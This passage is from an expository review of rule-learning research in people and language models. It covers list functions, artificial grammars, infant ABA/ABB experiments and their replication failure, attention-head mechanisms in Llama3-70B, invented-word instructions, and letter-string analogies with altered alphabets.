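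The yes-or-no format may exaggerate the difference. After one example, most numbers have less than an even chance of belonging to the set, so "no" is a sensible answer to nearly all of them. The human figures average the answers of at least nine people, who may have had different sets in mind, while ten runs of one model may give the same "no" ten times.

### List functions

A number concept only sorts numbers into members and non-members. To test whether people can learn a procedure, psychologists use list functions, in which a hidden function turns one list of numbers into another. Here is one example of an easy function:

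[1, 3, 9, 7] → [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]

Nearly everyone works out within three examples that it repeats each number. A harder one is:

[7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] → [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]

This function returns the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of the participants never learned it.

Both come from a set of 250 functions that Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues tested on people online in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024). Each person worked on ten randomly chosen functions, with eleven trials for each. On every trial, the person saw an input, typed a predicted output and then saw the correct one. For the 100 functions analysed in detail, accuracy averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 87% depending on the function. Random guessing would almost never produce a correct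 list. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and people with substantial experience averaged 53%.

Rule and colleagues excluded 106 of the 498 participants from these averages for rushing, repeating the same answer or getting fewer than ten answers right. Excluding people for low scores raises the average. However, in a repeat of the study with participants from another website, the same criteria excluded only one person, and accuracy was higher.

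For a machine, the difficulty is the number of possible programs, which grows exponentially with their length. Rule and colleagues' model, MPL, shortens the search by including operations that revise programs. It can learn the easy function above in three steps:

1. It memorizes the example as a program that works for that one list.
2. It splits the example into smaller ones. The output for [1, 3, 9, 7] is 1, 1 followed by the output for [3, 9, 7], which is 3, 3 followed by the output for [9, 7], and so on.
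3. It compares these lines and replaces whatever differs with variables. The result is "write the first number twice, then do the same to the rest".

With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL matched human performance, and so did Fleet, a similar model without the revising operations. With 5,000 steps, Fleet acquired far fewer functions, while MPL still acquired them at 84% or more of its earlier rate. People typically answered in about 15 seconds. In that time, 5,000 steps is near the upper limit for people if they need 5 to 10 milliseconds to consider each hypothesis, but they consider only a few dozen hypotheses if each takes half a second or more. MPL stayed within the range of human performance even with 20 steps.

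The 100 functions suit MPL, though, because most require the kinds of revision built into it. MPL got every trial wrong on twelve functions, including reversing a list, adding up its numbers and finding the largest. People's accuracy on those three was well above 50%.

### Proposing rules and checking them

The simplest way to give the task to a language model is to show it the example pairs and a new input and ask for the output. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, found that GPT-4 solved 31% of a random 100 of the functions this way. They then had it propose rules and check them:

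1. GPT-4 reads the examples and proposes 64 rules in English.
2. It turns each rule into a program in Python, a common programming language.
3. A computer runs every program on the examples.
4. A program that reproduces all of them produces the answer for the new input. If none does, GPT-4 can see the errors and revise its programs, and the one that fits the most examples is the fallback.

This raised the score to 69%. Asking for 64 programs without the English rules gave 59%, so most of the gain came from having programs that a computer could check. Unlike Ellis's system, the method doesn't weigh the surviving rules against each other, so nothing in it would favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" when both fit.

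In the same year, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used a similar method on all 250 functions. GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time and had up to three rounds to improve the best one. They scored it in two ways:

| Method | New outputs correct | Functions with every new output correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked for outputs directly | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4's rules, run as programs | 71.2% | 61.2% |

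When GPT-4 gave outputs directly, it was often right on some inputs for a function and wrong on others. A learner that had the rule and applied it reliably would be right on all of them, so GPT-4 probably produced some of its correct outputs without applying the rule.

Qiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules itself, instead of having a computer run them, and its accuracy dropped. The drop was largest on a task with invented words, where the share of problems it solved completely fell from over 80% to almost zero. The researchers concluded that language models were very good at proposing rules and poor at applying them. GPT-4 had little trouble applying its rules for "wudsy", but those rules were short descriptions of single objects, while many list functions take several steps.

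When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to patch it, in one case changing "remove the value 2" to "remove 6 if the list contains a 6, and otherwise remove 2". GPT-4 was also more easily misled than people when Qiu and colleagues altered one or two numbers in some of the example outputs.

GPT-4's rules could be as good as people's. One function turns [97, 97, 97, 97] into [97, 97, 97] and [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] into [76, 17]. GPT-4 proposed removing the last occurrence of each number, while one person in effect removed the first. Both rules fit these examples, but they give different outputs for [1, 2, 2, 1].

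Later work casts doubt on the claim that the models propose rules well. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, applied Wang's method to Rule's 100 functions and checked the proposed rules as well as the outputs. At least one of the 64 proposed rules matched the true one in only 46% of trials. Some failures were unavoidable because the early trials had too few examples to determine the rule. When neither the 64 rules nor the eight summaries made from them included a correct one, the final program still gave the right output 37% of the time, so scoring only the outputs would have hidden these failures to find the rule. Parab and colleagues describe the method's overall performance as comparable to people's, but they credited the method with a function once it had solved it, while Rule and colleagues also required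 every later answer to be right. The method also needed up to 257 language model calls per task.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' limited-pool model makes only five proposals per step, yet it predicted which of the 250 functions people would find hard much better than Rule's model, MPL, did with 500,000 search steps. This comparison favors the newer model because MPL's small programming language could not express 150 of the functions. On the 100 easier ones, the newer model still matched people's learning curves best for 70. Its five proposals also draw on the language model's training, so they don't show that learning these functions takes little computation overall.

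### Reasoning models

Piriyakulkij and colleagues left reasoning models out, partly because developers train them to find one best answer and the method needs many plausible ones. In *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 76.0% of the 250 list functions when asked directly, without an outside program to check its rules. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model from the same company, solved 60.4%, and GPT-4o solved 34.8%. No scores on this task appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026.

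*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that written reasoning can make models worse at inferring rules, using games such as chess and poker with hidden extra rules. GPT-4o judged whether the models' stated rules were correct, and it could be lenient. For a chess piece that moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one diagonally, it accepted a rule that left out "any number of squares".

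*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) provides evidence on whether models that state a rule well can also use it. In its text games, models that stated the hidden rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some of the models may have succeeded by going back to examples they had already seen.

### Functions with guaranteed answers

The examples given for a list function may not single out one rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that its examples do, by using functions from classes that theorists have already studied. These functions change strings of letters, and each change depends only on nearby letters, as in "change *a* to *b* if the letter before it is *b*".

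The benchmark has three classes. In one, the change depends on earlier letters of the input, so the example rule turns *baa* into *bba*. In another, it depends on earlier letters of the output, so the same rule gives *bbb*, because the middle *a* has already become *b* when the last *a* is processed. The third class works from right to left, and the change depends on the output letters that follow.

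The number of letters that matter, including the one that changes, is k, which is 2 in the example. For the input-based class, the outputs for all strings of up to k letters are enough to identify the function. With the letters *a* and *b* and k = 2, there are six such strings: *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. A known algorithm can recover the function efficiently from such examples. Each function also has a unique shortest description, so the correct rule is unambiguous. The examples are sufficient because the hypothesis space is limited, and Hua and colleagues tell the model the class, the letters and k.

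The table shows how often a model's rules reproduced all the examples in its prompt, for input-based functions with four letters and three rules. Each figure comes from ten functions.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, did best, but their scores and DeepSeek-V3's fell as k grew. GPT-4o failed even at k = 2. At k = 4, o3-mini still found 73% of the individual rules, but one missing or wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong. Models most often missed a rule or made it too general. Sometimes they listed special cases instead of the general rule, much as GPT-4 had done with "wudsy".

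The models' scores fell sharply when the prompt contained more examples than the models needed, but much less when it repeated the same examples. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A set of rules has to reproduce every example in the prompt, so an imperfect set is more likely to fail when new examples are added, but not when existing ones are repeated.

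The newest model in these tests was o3-mini, so the scores reflect models from early 2025. A model that knows the learning algorithm could also get a high score by following it step by step, without finding the pattern for itself. Hua and colleagues therefore added a fourth class, in which changes depend on both the input and the output, and which has no known reliable learning algorithm.

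## Sequences and instructions in invented words

Psychologists gave people strings of letters from small formal systems long before anyone gave them to language models. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorize strings from a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with a letter. To make a string, you start at the entrance and follow any path of arrows to an exit, writing down the letters in order. An arrow may loop back to the point it left, so a letter can repeat. One grammar that Reber's group used in several experiments has the letters M, R, T, V and X. It allows MTTVRX, VXVT and VXM, but not MVRTR.

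As *Implicit learning* (2023) notes, people usually aren't told about a grammar while they study the strings. Afterwards they sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Most do better than chance, but they can't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar's structure without being aware of it, which he called implicit learning. The result also mattered for the study of language. According to *Implicit learning 50 years on*, the grammars of real languages seemed too complicated for a newborn to learn, and one response was to suppose that children are born with a universal grammar. Reber's experiment suggested that children might learn a grammar without trying.

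### Judging by letter pairs

People could also beat chance with much simpler knowledge. VXVT contains the pairs VX, XV and VT, and someone who has noticed which pairs occur can reject any new string with an unfamiliar pair. Reber's subjects often mentioned pairs when they described what they had learned. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this explanation on French psychology students.

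In their first experiment, one group never saw a whole string. These students studied a list of 51 letter pairs, cut from the same 20 strings that the other groups studied, with each pair in about the right proportion. Such a list leaves out most of the grammar, yet this group judged new strings just as the others did. (The comparison concerns strings with possible first and last letters, since earlier work had already found that people learn which letters can start or end a string.)

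The second experiment included ungrammatical strings made entirely of familiar pairs in the wrong places. For instance, if VXVT and VXM are both allowed, every pair in VXVXM is familiar, but the grammar may still forbid the whole string. The students were very bad at rejecting these strings, though better than chance. In the third experiment, some students only had to say which pairs they recognized. Perruchet and Pacteau used these answers to simulate grammaticality judgements, and the simulation was enough to explain other students' performance on the ordinary test.

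On this account, people can't state the grammar because they learned pairs instead, which they consciously recognize when asked. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings.

The better-than-chance result in the second experiment means that people know something besides pairs. They may know the grammar, but they may instead know triples of letters, which Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) added to their account in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* when they answered Reber and another critic. They may also notice that a new string resembles one they remember. Better evidence for rules comes from transfer experiments, in which the new strings follow the old grammar but use different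 letters, so no pair is familiar. People still do somewhat better than chance, but a simple simulated learner that stores only the pairs and triples from the training strings can also transfer, and it does so better than people.

### ABA and ABB

In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues used a far simpler rule and tested it with syllables that had not appeared in training. Seven-month-old infants listened to about two minutes of synthesized speech. Half heard three-syllable sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other half heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Each infant heard 16 different sentences, three times each.

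The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", were new to both groups. A light flashed to one side of the infant while a speaker behind the light repeated one sentence. The speaker stopped when the infant had looked away for two seconds, or after 15 seconds. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so those who had learned ABA should look longer during "wo fe fe".

| Experiment | Old pattern | Other pattern | Infants who looked longer for the other pattern |
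|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment controlled for an accidental cue in the first experiment's materials. Some of the training sentences had the same sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants as the test sentences with the same pattern, so infants might have learned that sequence instead of the pattern. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB because both contain a doubled syllable. ABA doesn't, so infants could have told it apart from ABB just by noticing the doubling.

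Marcus and his colleagues argued that no statistics over particular syllables could explain these results. An infant who had tracked how often "ti" follows "ga" would know nothing about "wo" and "fe", because every probability involving them would be zero in both test patterns. They also trained a simple recurrent network, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next. It learned the training sentences but couldn't distinguish the test patterns, because training had adjusted its connections for each syllable separately. They concluded that infants must have rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

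Neural network modellers objected at once, and *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers about ten of their models. Seidenberg and Elman pointed out that infants come to the experiment with months of experience, which the network lacked. They first trained a recurrent network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. After further training on ABA and ABB sentences, its output was near 0 for new ABA sentences and between 0.62 and 0.85 for new ABB ones. Marcus answered that the training signal was itself a symbolic rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that the signal came from outside and put no rule into the network. That seems right to Alhama and Zuidema, but they object that the infants got no such signal and heard only one pattern in training.

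During the test, Altmann and Dienes froze some of their network's connections and let the others keep learning, so that the network could attach new syllables to an old pattern. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllable when the test sentences followed the old pattern. But Marcus noted that the syllable it predicted most strongly sometimes fit one pattern and sometimes the other. Shultz's network represented each syllable as a number and learned to reproduce whole sentences, but it failed on numbers outside its training range. Several other models succeeded with a built-in repetition detector, so their success largely supports Marcus's argument.

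Most of these models only had to respond differently to the two patterns, and Alhama and Zuidema stress that a model can do this without having the rule. Looking times have the same weakness, because an infant who looks longer at "wo fe fe" has noticed some difference but might not be able to predict the last syllable.

The rule "any three syllables" also fits every ABA sentence the infants heard. Frank and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model rules it out using the size principle from the number game, which favours the rule that allows fewer sentences. The eight syllables in the first experiment make 512 possible sentences, of which 64 have matching first and last syllables, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of the matching rule by eight. Endress doubted that people reason this way. In his experiment, people who had learned ABB from spoken syllables preferred AAB in a human voice to ABB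 in monkey calls. Frank replied that this showed a preference about voices rather than rules.

### The infants, 27 years later

All of this assumes that the infants learned the pattern. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 30 laboratories, with new syllables chosen to be distinct in many languages. The study tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old and analysed data from 650. On the first test sentence, the infants looked for 7.27 seconds on average when it had the familiar pattern and 7.71 seconds when it had the other one. By the twelfth sentence the difference had reversed, and there was no overall difference across the test. The data were about 30 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Only one of the 31 samples, with 15 infants, showed an effect.

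The new syllables may have been harder in some way nobody has noticed, though Visser and colleagues think this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, had already found no effect in a close replication with the original syllables in several Dutch laboratories. By contrast, *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is above zero but well below the 0.76 to 1.19 of the original experiments. Pooled results tend to be too high if laboratories don't publish their failures, so the 30-laboratory figure deserves more weight.

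Any learner, infant or not, that passes a test with new syllables must have something more than statistics about particular items. But it is no longer safe to cite seven-month-olds as an example of a learner that passes, or to fault a network for failing where babies are said to succeed.

### The same patterns in a language model

Language models can be tested more directly, because they can complete a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two complete examples and the start of a third. For instance:

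lamp river lamp, glass orbit glass, stone cloud …

The answer is "stone". The researchers drew the words at random from the model's tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. Llama3-70B solved 95% of 2,000 such problems. The model had seen these tokens in training, but nothing it had learned about lamps and rivers could help it choose between "stone" and "cloud".

Yang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. Llama is a transformer, a network that processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that compare one position in the text with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. They propose that three sets of heads work in turn:

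1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third word of each example. They find the earlier word that is the same and copy its position, not the word itself. In "lamp river lamp", the last "lamp" gets a mark that amounts to "same as the first", or A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last word of each example, find an A there each time, and predict that an A comes next.
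3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that fills the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it out as the answer, "stone".

To test this, Yang and colleagues needed to separate a word from its role. They used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp, glass orbit glass | stone cloud … | stone |
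| ABB | river lamp lamp, orbit glass glass | cloud stone … | stone |

The examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the right answer is the same word, but the role of these words differs. Yang and colleagues ran the model on the ABB prompt, recorded the output of some heads, and put it in place of the same heads' output on the ABA prompt. The answer should stay "stone" if those heads carry the word itself, but shift to "cloud", the second word of the unfinished example, if they carry the role B. The model shifted towards "cloud" when the output came from early layers at the last word of the examples, or from middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the first two stages should be.

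For the third stage, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words of the prompt. The heads in later layers then carried over the word itself. The heads also attended to the positions the proposal predicts. When they disabled the highest-scoring heads in any of the three sets, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all of them were disabled.

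Researchers already knew of a simpler mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. This helps with repeated text but not here, because "cloud" hasn't occurred before. The heads in the second stage are mostly not induction heads, and the correlation between the two scores is only 0.13.

This mechanism has the main ingredients of symbol processing. A mark stands for a role regardless of which word fills it, a later step works only on the marks, and a final step looks up the word that a mark refers to, as a computer program looks up the value of a variable. Yang and colleagues take this as support for both sides of the old dispute about neural networks, because the model learned the mechanism from data but seems to need it.

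The marks aren't purely abstract, because the outputs of the first two sets of heads still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The patching tests were also limited to 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. With two rules and three-word examples, A and B need only mean "copy the first word" and "copy the second". Symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense can also combine into larger structures, which this task doesn't require. Still, the result rules out the idea that the model gets these answers from associations between particular words.

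### What makes the mechanism appear

Llama's training was too large and varied to show where the mechanism came from. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with one example each. They measured how far a network relied on an abstract role by changing its internal representation of that role. They first averaged the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. While the network worked on a new problem, they subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer required by the opposite rule.

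| What they varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always had the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The first row isn't surprising, because the networks failed to generalize with 200 examples. In the last row, every word was always an A or always a B in training, so a network could answer with the A-word from the unfinished part whenever the example ended in an A-word, without checking whether two words were the same. These networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so that the old A-words became B-words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies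 passed.

Networks with small vocabularies reached high accuracy with a low flip rate, but when Li and Webb kept training them for much longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, a change that accuracy didn't reveal. So two networks with equal accuracy, or one network at different points in training, can be solving the problem in different ways.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that looked useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more on average. A plain network of stacked layers without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps to become accurate. A second task, in which "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" calls for "tall", gave similar results, with the flip rate falling from 100% to 44% when each word could be only a name or only a description.

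This is strong evidence against the view that a network needs built-in variables to learn such rules. But Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first of Llama's three sets of heads, the set that works out the rule. They applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating their internal representations until the right word was in the position for output. Li and Webb suspect that the other two sets develop only with training on a greater variety of rules, but they haven't yet tested this.

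### Instructions in an invented language

ABA has one variable repeated and nothing inside anything else. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, used rules that feed into each other. Their participants learned invented words by seeing which row of coloured circles each instruction produced:

| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
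| wif | green |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it. "Kiki" takes everything on its left and everything on its right and swaps them. Now consider "zup fep kiki dax blicket lug". Other examples had shown that "kiki" applies last, so:

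1. The left side, "zup fep", gives yellow yellow yellow.
2. The right side, "dax blicket lug", gives red blue red.
3. "Kiki" swaps them, which gives red blue red yellow yellow yellow.

Participants had seen "zup" only on its own, and no example had more than five words. They correctly followed 72.5% of instructions as long and complex as this one. On single functions, after two examples of each, they averaged 84.3%, or 72.0% including people excluded for inattention or for not passing the study phase. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right. As with the infants, the comparison was uneven, because the people already spoke a language and the networks had no prior training.

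The mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. When they got an instruction with "kiki" wrong, they often joined the two sides without swapping them. Lake and colleagues call this preference iconic concatenation, meaning that what comes first in the instruction comes first in the response. A second experiment asked questions that had no single right answer. In one, people were told that "dax" means red and had to respond to "zup" with only red and blue circles available. Of 22 people, 18 answered with a single blue circle. Children similarly take a new word to name the object whose name they don't yet know, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity.

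These inductive biases suit real languages, where words seldom share a meaning and word order often matches the order of the things described. They misled people here because the designers deliberately chose functions that violate them. A machine without these biases might do better than people on "kiki" but worse at guessing what people mean by a new word.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to give a network the missing experience by training it on many small tasks of this kind. Each task came with its own study examples, and the meanings of the words changed from one task to the next, so the network had to work out what "dax" meant from the examples each time. Lake and Baroni report that the network generalized as systematically as people, and present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

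An obvious objection is that the training supplies the ability under test. If a network has practised combining invented words many thousands of times, then when it combines more of them it is generalizing within a familiar kind of puzzle. On this view, the systematicity came from whoever designed the training tasks, much as Marcus thought the rule in Seidenberg and Elman's model came from its training signal.

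The reply is that practising how to work out meanings is different from being told them. The training never included the answers to the test, and the human participants had also practised, by learning new words and using them in new sentences all their lives. Such targeted practice isn't always necessary either. Llama3-70B can handle ABA patterns even though, as far as anyone knows, it was not trained specifically on them.

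Lake and Baroni's network seems a good reply to anyone who says that networks cannot acquire the ability. But the evidence favours the critics on how widely the acquired ability applies, because Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the same network performed poorly on rules only slightly outside its training.

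## Letter-string analogies and altered alphabets

Letter-string analogies also use short strings, but unlike the words in an ABA pattern, the letters are not interchangeable, because the answers depend on the order of the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced these analogies in the 1980s. In a typical problem, the learner sees *abc* change to *abd* and has to change *ijk* in the same way, inferring the rule from that single example.

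Several rules fit the example but give different answers for new strings:

| Rule | *ijk* becomes | *xyz* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last letter to the next one in the alphabet | *ijl* | ? |
| Change the last letter to *d* | *ijd* | *xyd* |
| Change every *c* to *d* | *ijk* | *xyz* |
| Change the whole string to *abd* | *abd* | *abd* |

Most people answer *ijl*. Their rule uses the relations "last" and "next", while the other rules mention particular letters. The example doesn't require their rule, so choosing it reflects an inductive bias towards relations.

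The popular rule fails on *xyz*, because no letter follows *z*. One solution is to return to the beginning of the alphabet and answer *xya*. A less obvious answer is *wyz*. The string *abc* starts with the first letter of the alphabet and *xyz* ends with the last, so they mirror each other. Changing the last letter of *abc* to the next one therefore corresponds to changing the first letter of *xyz* to the previous one.

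Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat that could find answers like this. It builds a description of the strings in many small steps, chosen partly at random. One step might record that *b* follows *a*, and another might pair the *c* in *abc* with the *k* in *ijk*. The choices become less random as the description becomes more coherent. If a rule fails, for example because *z* has no next letter, Copycat can replace a concept with a related one, such as "next" with "previous" and "last" with "first". Different runs can give different answers. Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied the program's concepts and the order of the alphabet, so it models how people use such knowledge but not how they acquire it.

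### GPT-3 against undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of these problems to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4. There were six kinds of change:

- **Extend:** *abcd* → *abcde*
- **Next letter:** *abcd* → *abce*
- **Previous letter:** *bcde* → *acde*
- **Remove a repeat:** *abbcde* → *abcde*
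- **Fix a letter:** *abcwe* → *abcde*
- **Sort:** *adcbe* → *abcde*

In the simplest problems, the new string was an ordinary one such as *ijkl*. Harder problems changed its form. Given *abcd* → *abce*, for example, the learner might have to apply the same rule to 1 2 3 4 (giving 1 2 3 5) or *iijjkkll* (giving *iijjkkmm*). The hardest problems combined three such changes in form.

GPT-3 was more accurate than the students overall, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. It also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.70 between its accuracy and theirs across types. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did similarly well on some other analogies, including number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, and concluded that it could reason by analogy without training on the task. Many researchers at the time doubted that any neural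 network could do this.

One objection was contamination. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, pointed out that Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that web pages discuss letter-string problems. GPT-3 might have learned from those pages, or from the many places where the alphabet appears in its usual order.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West therefore reordered the alphabet so that it began with *x y l k w b f z t n j r* and ended with *u o p d i c s e*. The rule "change the last letter to the next one" works for any ordered list, so a learner who has the rule should be able to apply it to the new order. Having often seen *i j k l m* would not help with an order made up for the experiment, and the usual order may even suggest a wrong answer.

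Suppose *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*. To find what *p d i c* changes to:

1. Find *b f z t* in the list. The four letters are next to each other and in order.
2. Compare the letters that differ. The first string ends in *t* and the second in *n*, which comes right after *t* in the list. The rule is again "change the last letter to the next one".
3. Find *p d i c*. These letters are also next to each other, and *s* comes after *c*.
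4. The answer is *p d i s*.

Someone who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer *p d i d*, and someone who just copied the new letter would answer *p d i n*.

Hodel and West also made the steps two letters long instead of one. With both alterations, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 did well only at removing repeats and sorting, where every letter in the answer is already in the string.

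Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the alteration gradual. (This is the same Mitchell who worked on Copycat.) They created 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved, and two alphabets made of symbols instead of letters. They later added harder problems in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The table gives accuracy averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets:

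| Changes to the form of the new string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets. The models' accuracy fell with reordered alphabets and fell further with symbols. Part of the second drop may come from the choice of problems, because the symbol problems involved only finding the next or previous item, never removing repeats or sorting.

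People's accuracy dropped substantially when a problem had both a symbol alphabet and one change of form. GPT-3's score of 33.3% in that row excludes the symbol problems, so its near tie with people is misleading.

Lewis and Mitchell's participants also outscored the models on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, contrary to the earlier result. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, but the participants Lewis and Mitchell recruited and paid online did better than Webb's students, so how GPT-3 compared with people depended partly on who took the test.

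Both studies marked an answer correct only if it was the one Webb and colleagues had intended. Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of the other answers and found that 39% of people's answers followed a different rule that fit the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If *bfghi* becomes *efghi*, the intended rule is to replace the letter that breaks the alphabetical sequence, so *hirkl* should become *hijkl*. Some people instead changed the first letter to *e* and answered *eirkl*. The scores therefore underestimate how often both people and models found a workable rule, but more so for people.

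### Is counting part of the analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

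In the problem above, such a program turns *b f z t* → *b f z n* into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10. *p d i c* becomes 21 22 23 24, so the answer is 21 22 23 25, which the program turns back into *p d i s*. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code or told it that positions mattered.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it used code, but got 21.7% right without it. The version that could run code got 22.5% when Webb and colleagues told it not to, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. GPT-4 improved somewhat when it reasoned in writing without code, but still did much worse than people.

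An earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), gives the results with code for each kind of change, with 20 problems of each kind:

| Kind of change | Correct with code | Errors that followed another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Next letter | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Previous letter | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeat | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Fix a letter | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 of 14 |

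All nine of GPT-4's errors on "extend" came from problems with steps of two letters, where it assumed a step of one and didn't use code to measure it. It did run the code on the only such problem it got right. On "fix a letter" it never gave the intended answer, but most of its answers followed some other rule that fit.

Because the shuffled alphabet was public before OpenAI finished collecting GPT-4's training data, Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new one. GPT-4 with code did equally well, so it probably had not memorized the answers.

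Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise, arguing that a solver needs to know only what "next" means in the list provided, not that *b* is the sixth letter and *p* the twenty-first. They also noted that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the puzzles to avoid arithmetic, such as working out that *t* comes eleven letters after *i*. Webb and colleagues had not tested GPT-4 with code on symbol alphabets.

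Lewis and Mitchell seem to be right that positions are unnecessary for steps of one letter, since the worked solution above didn't use any. When they gave GPT-4 an altered alphabet and asked for the letter after a given one, it was right almost every time.

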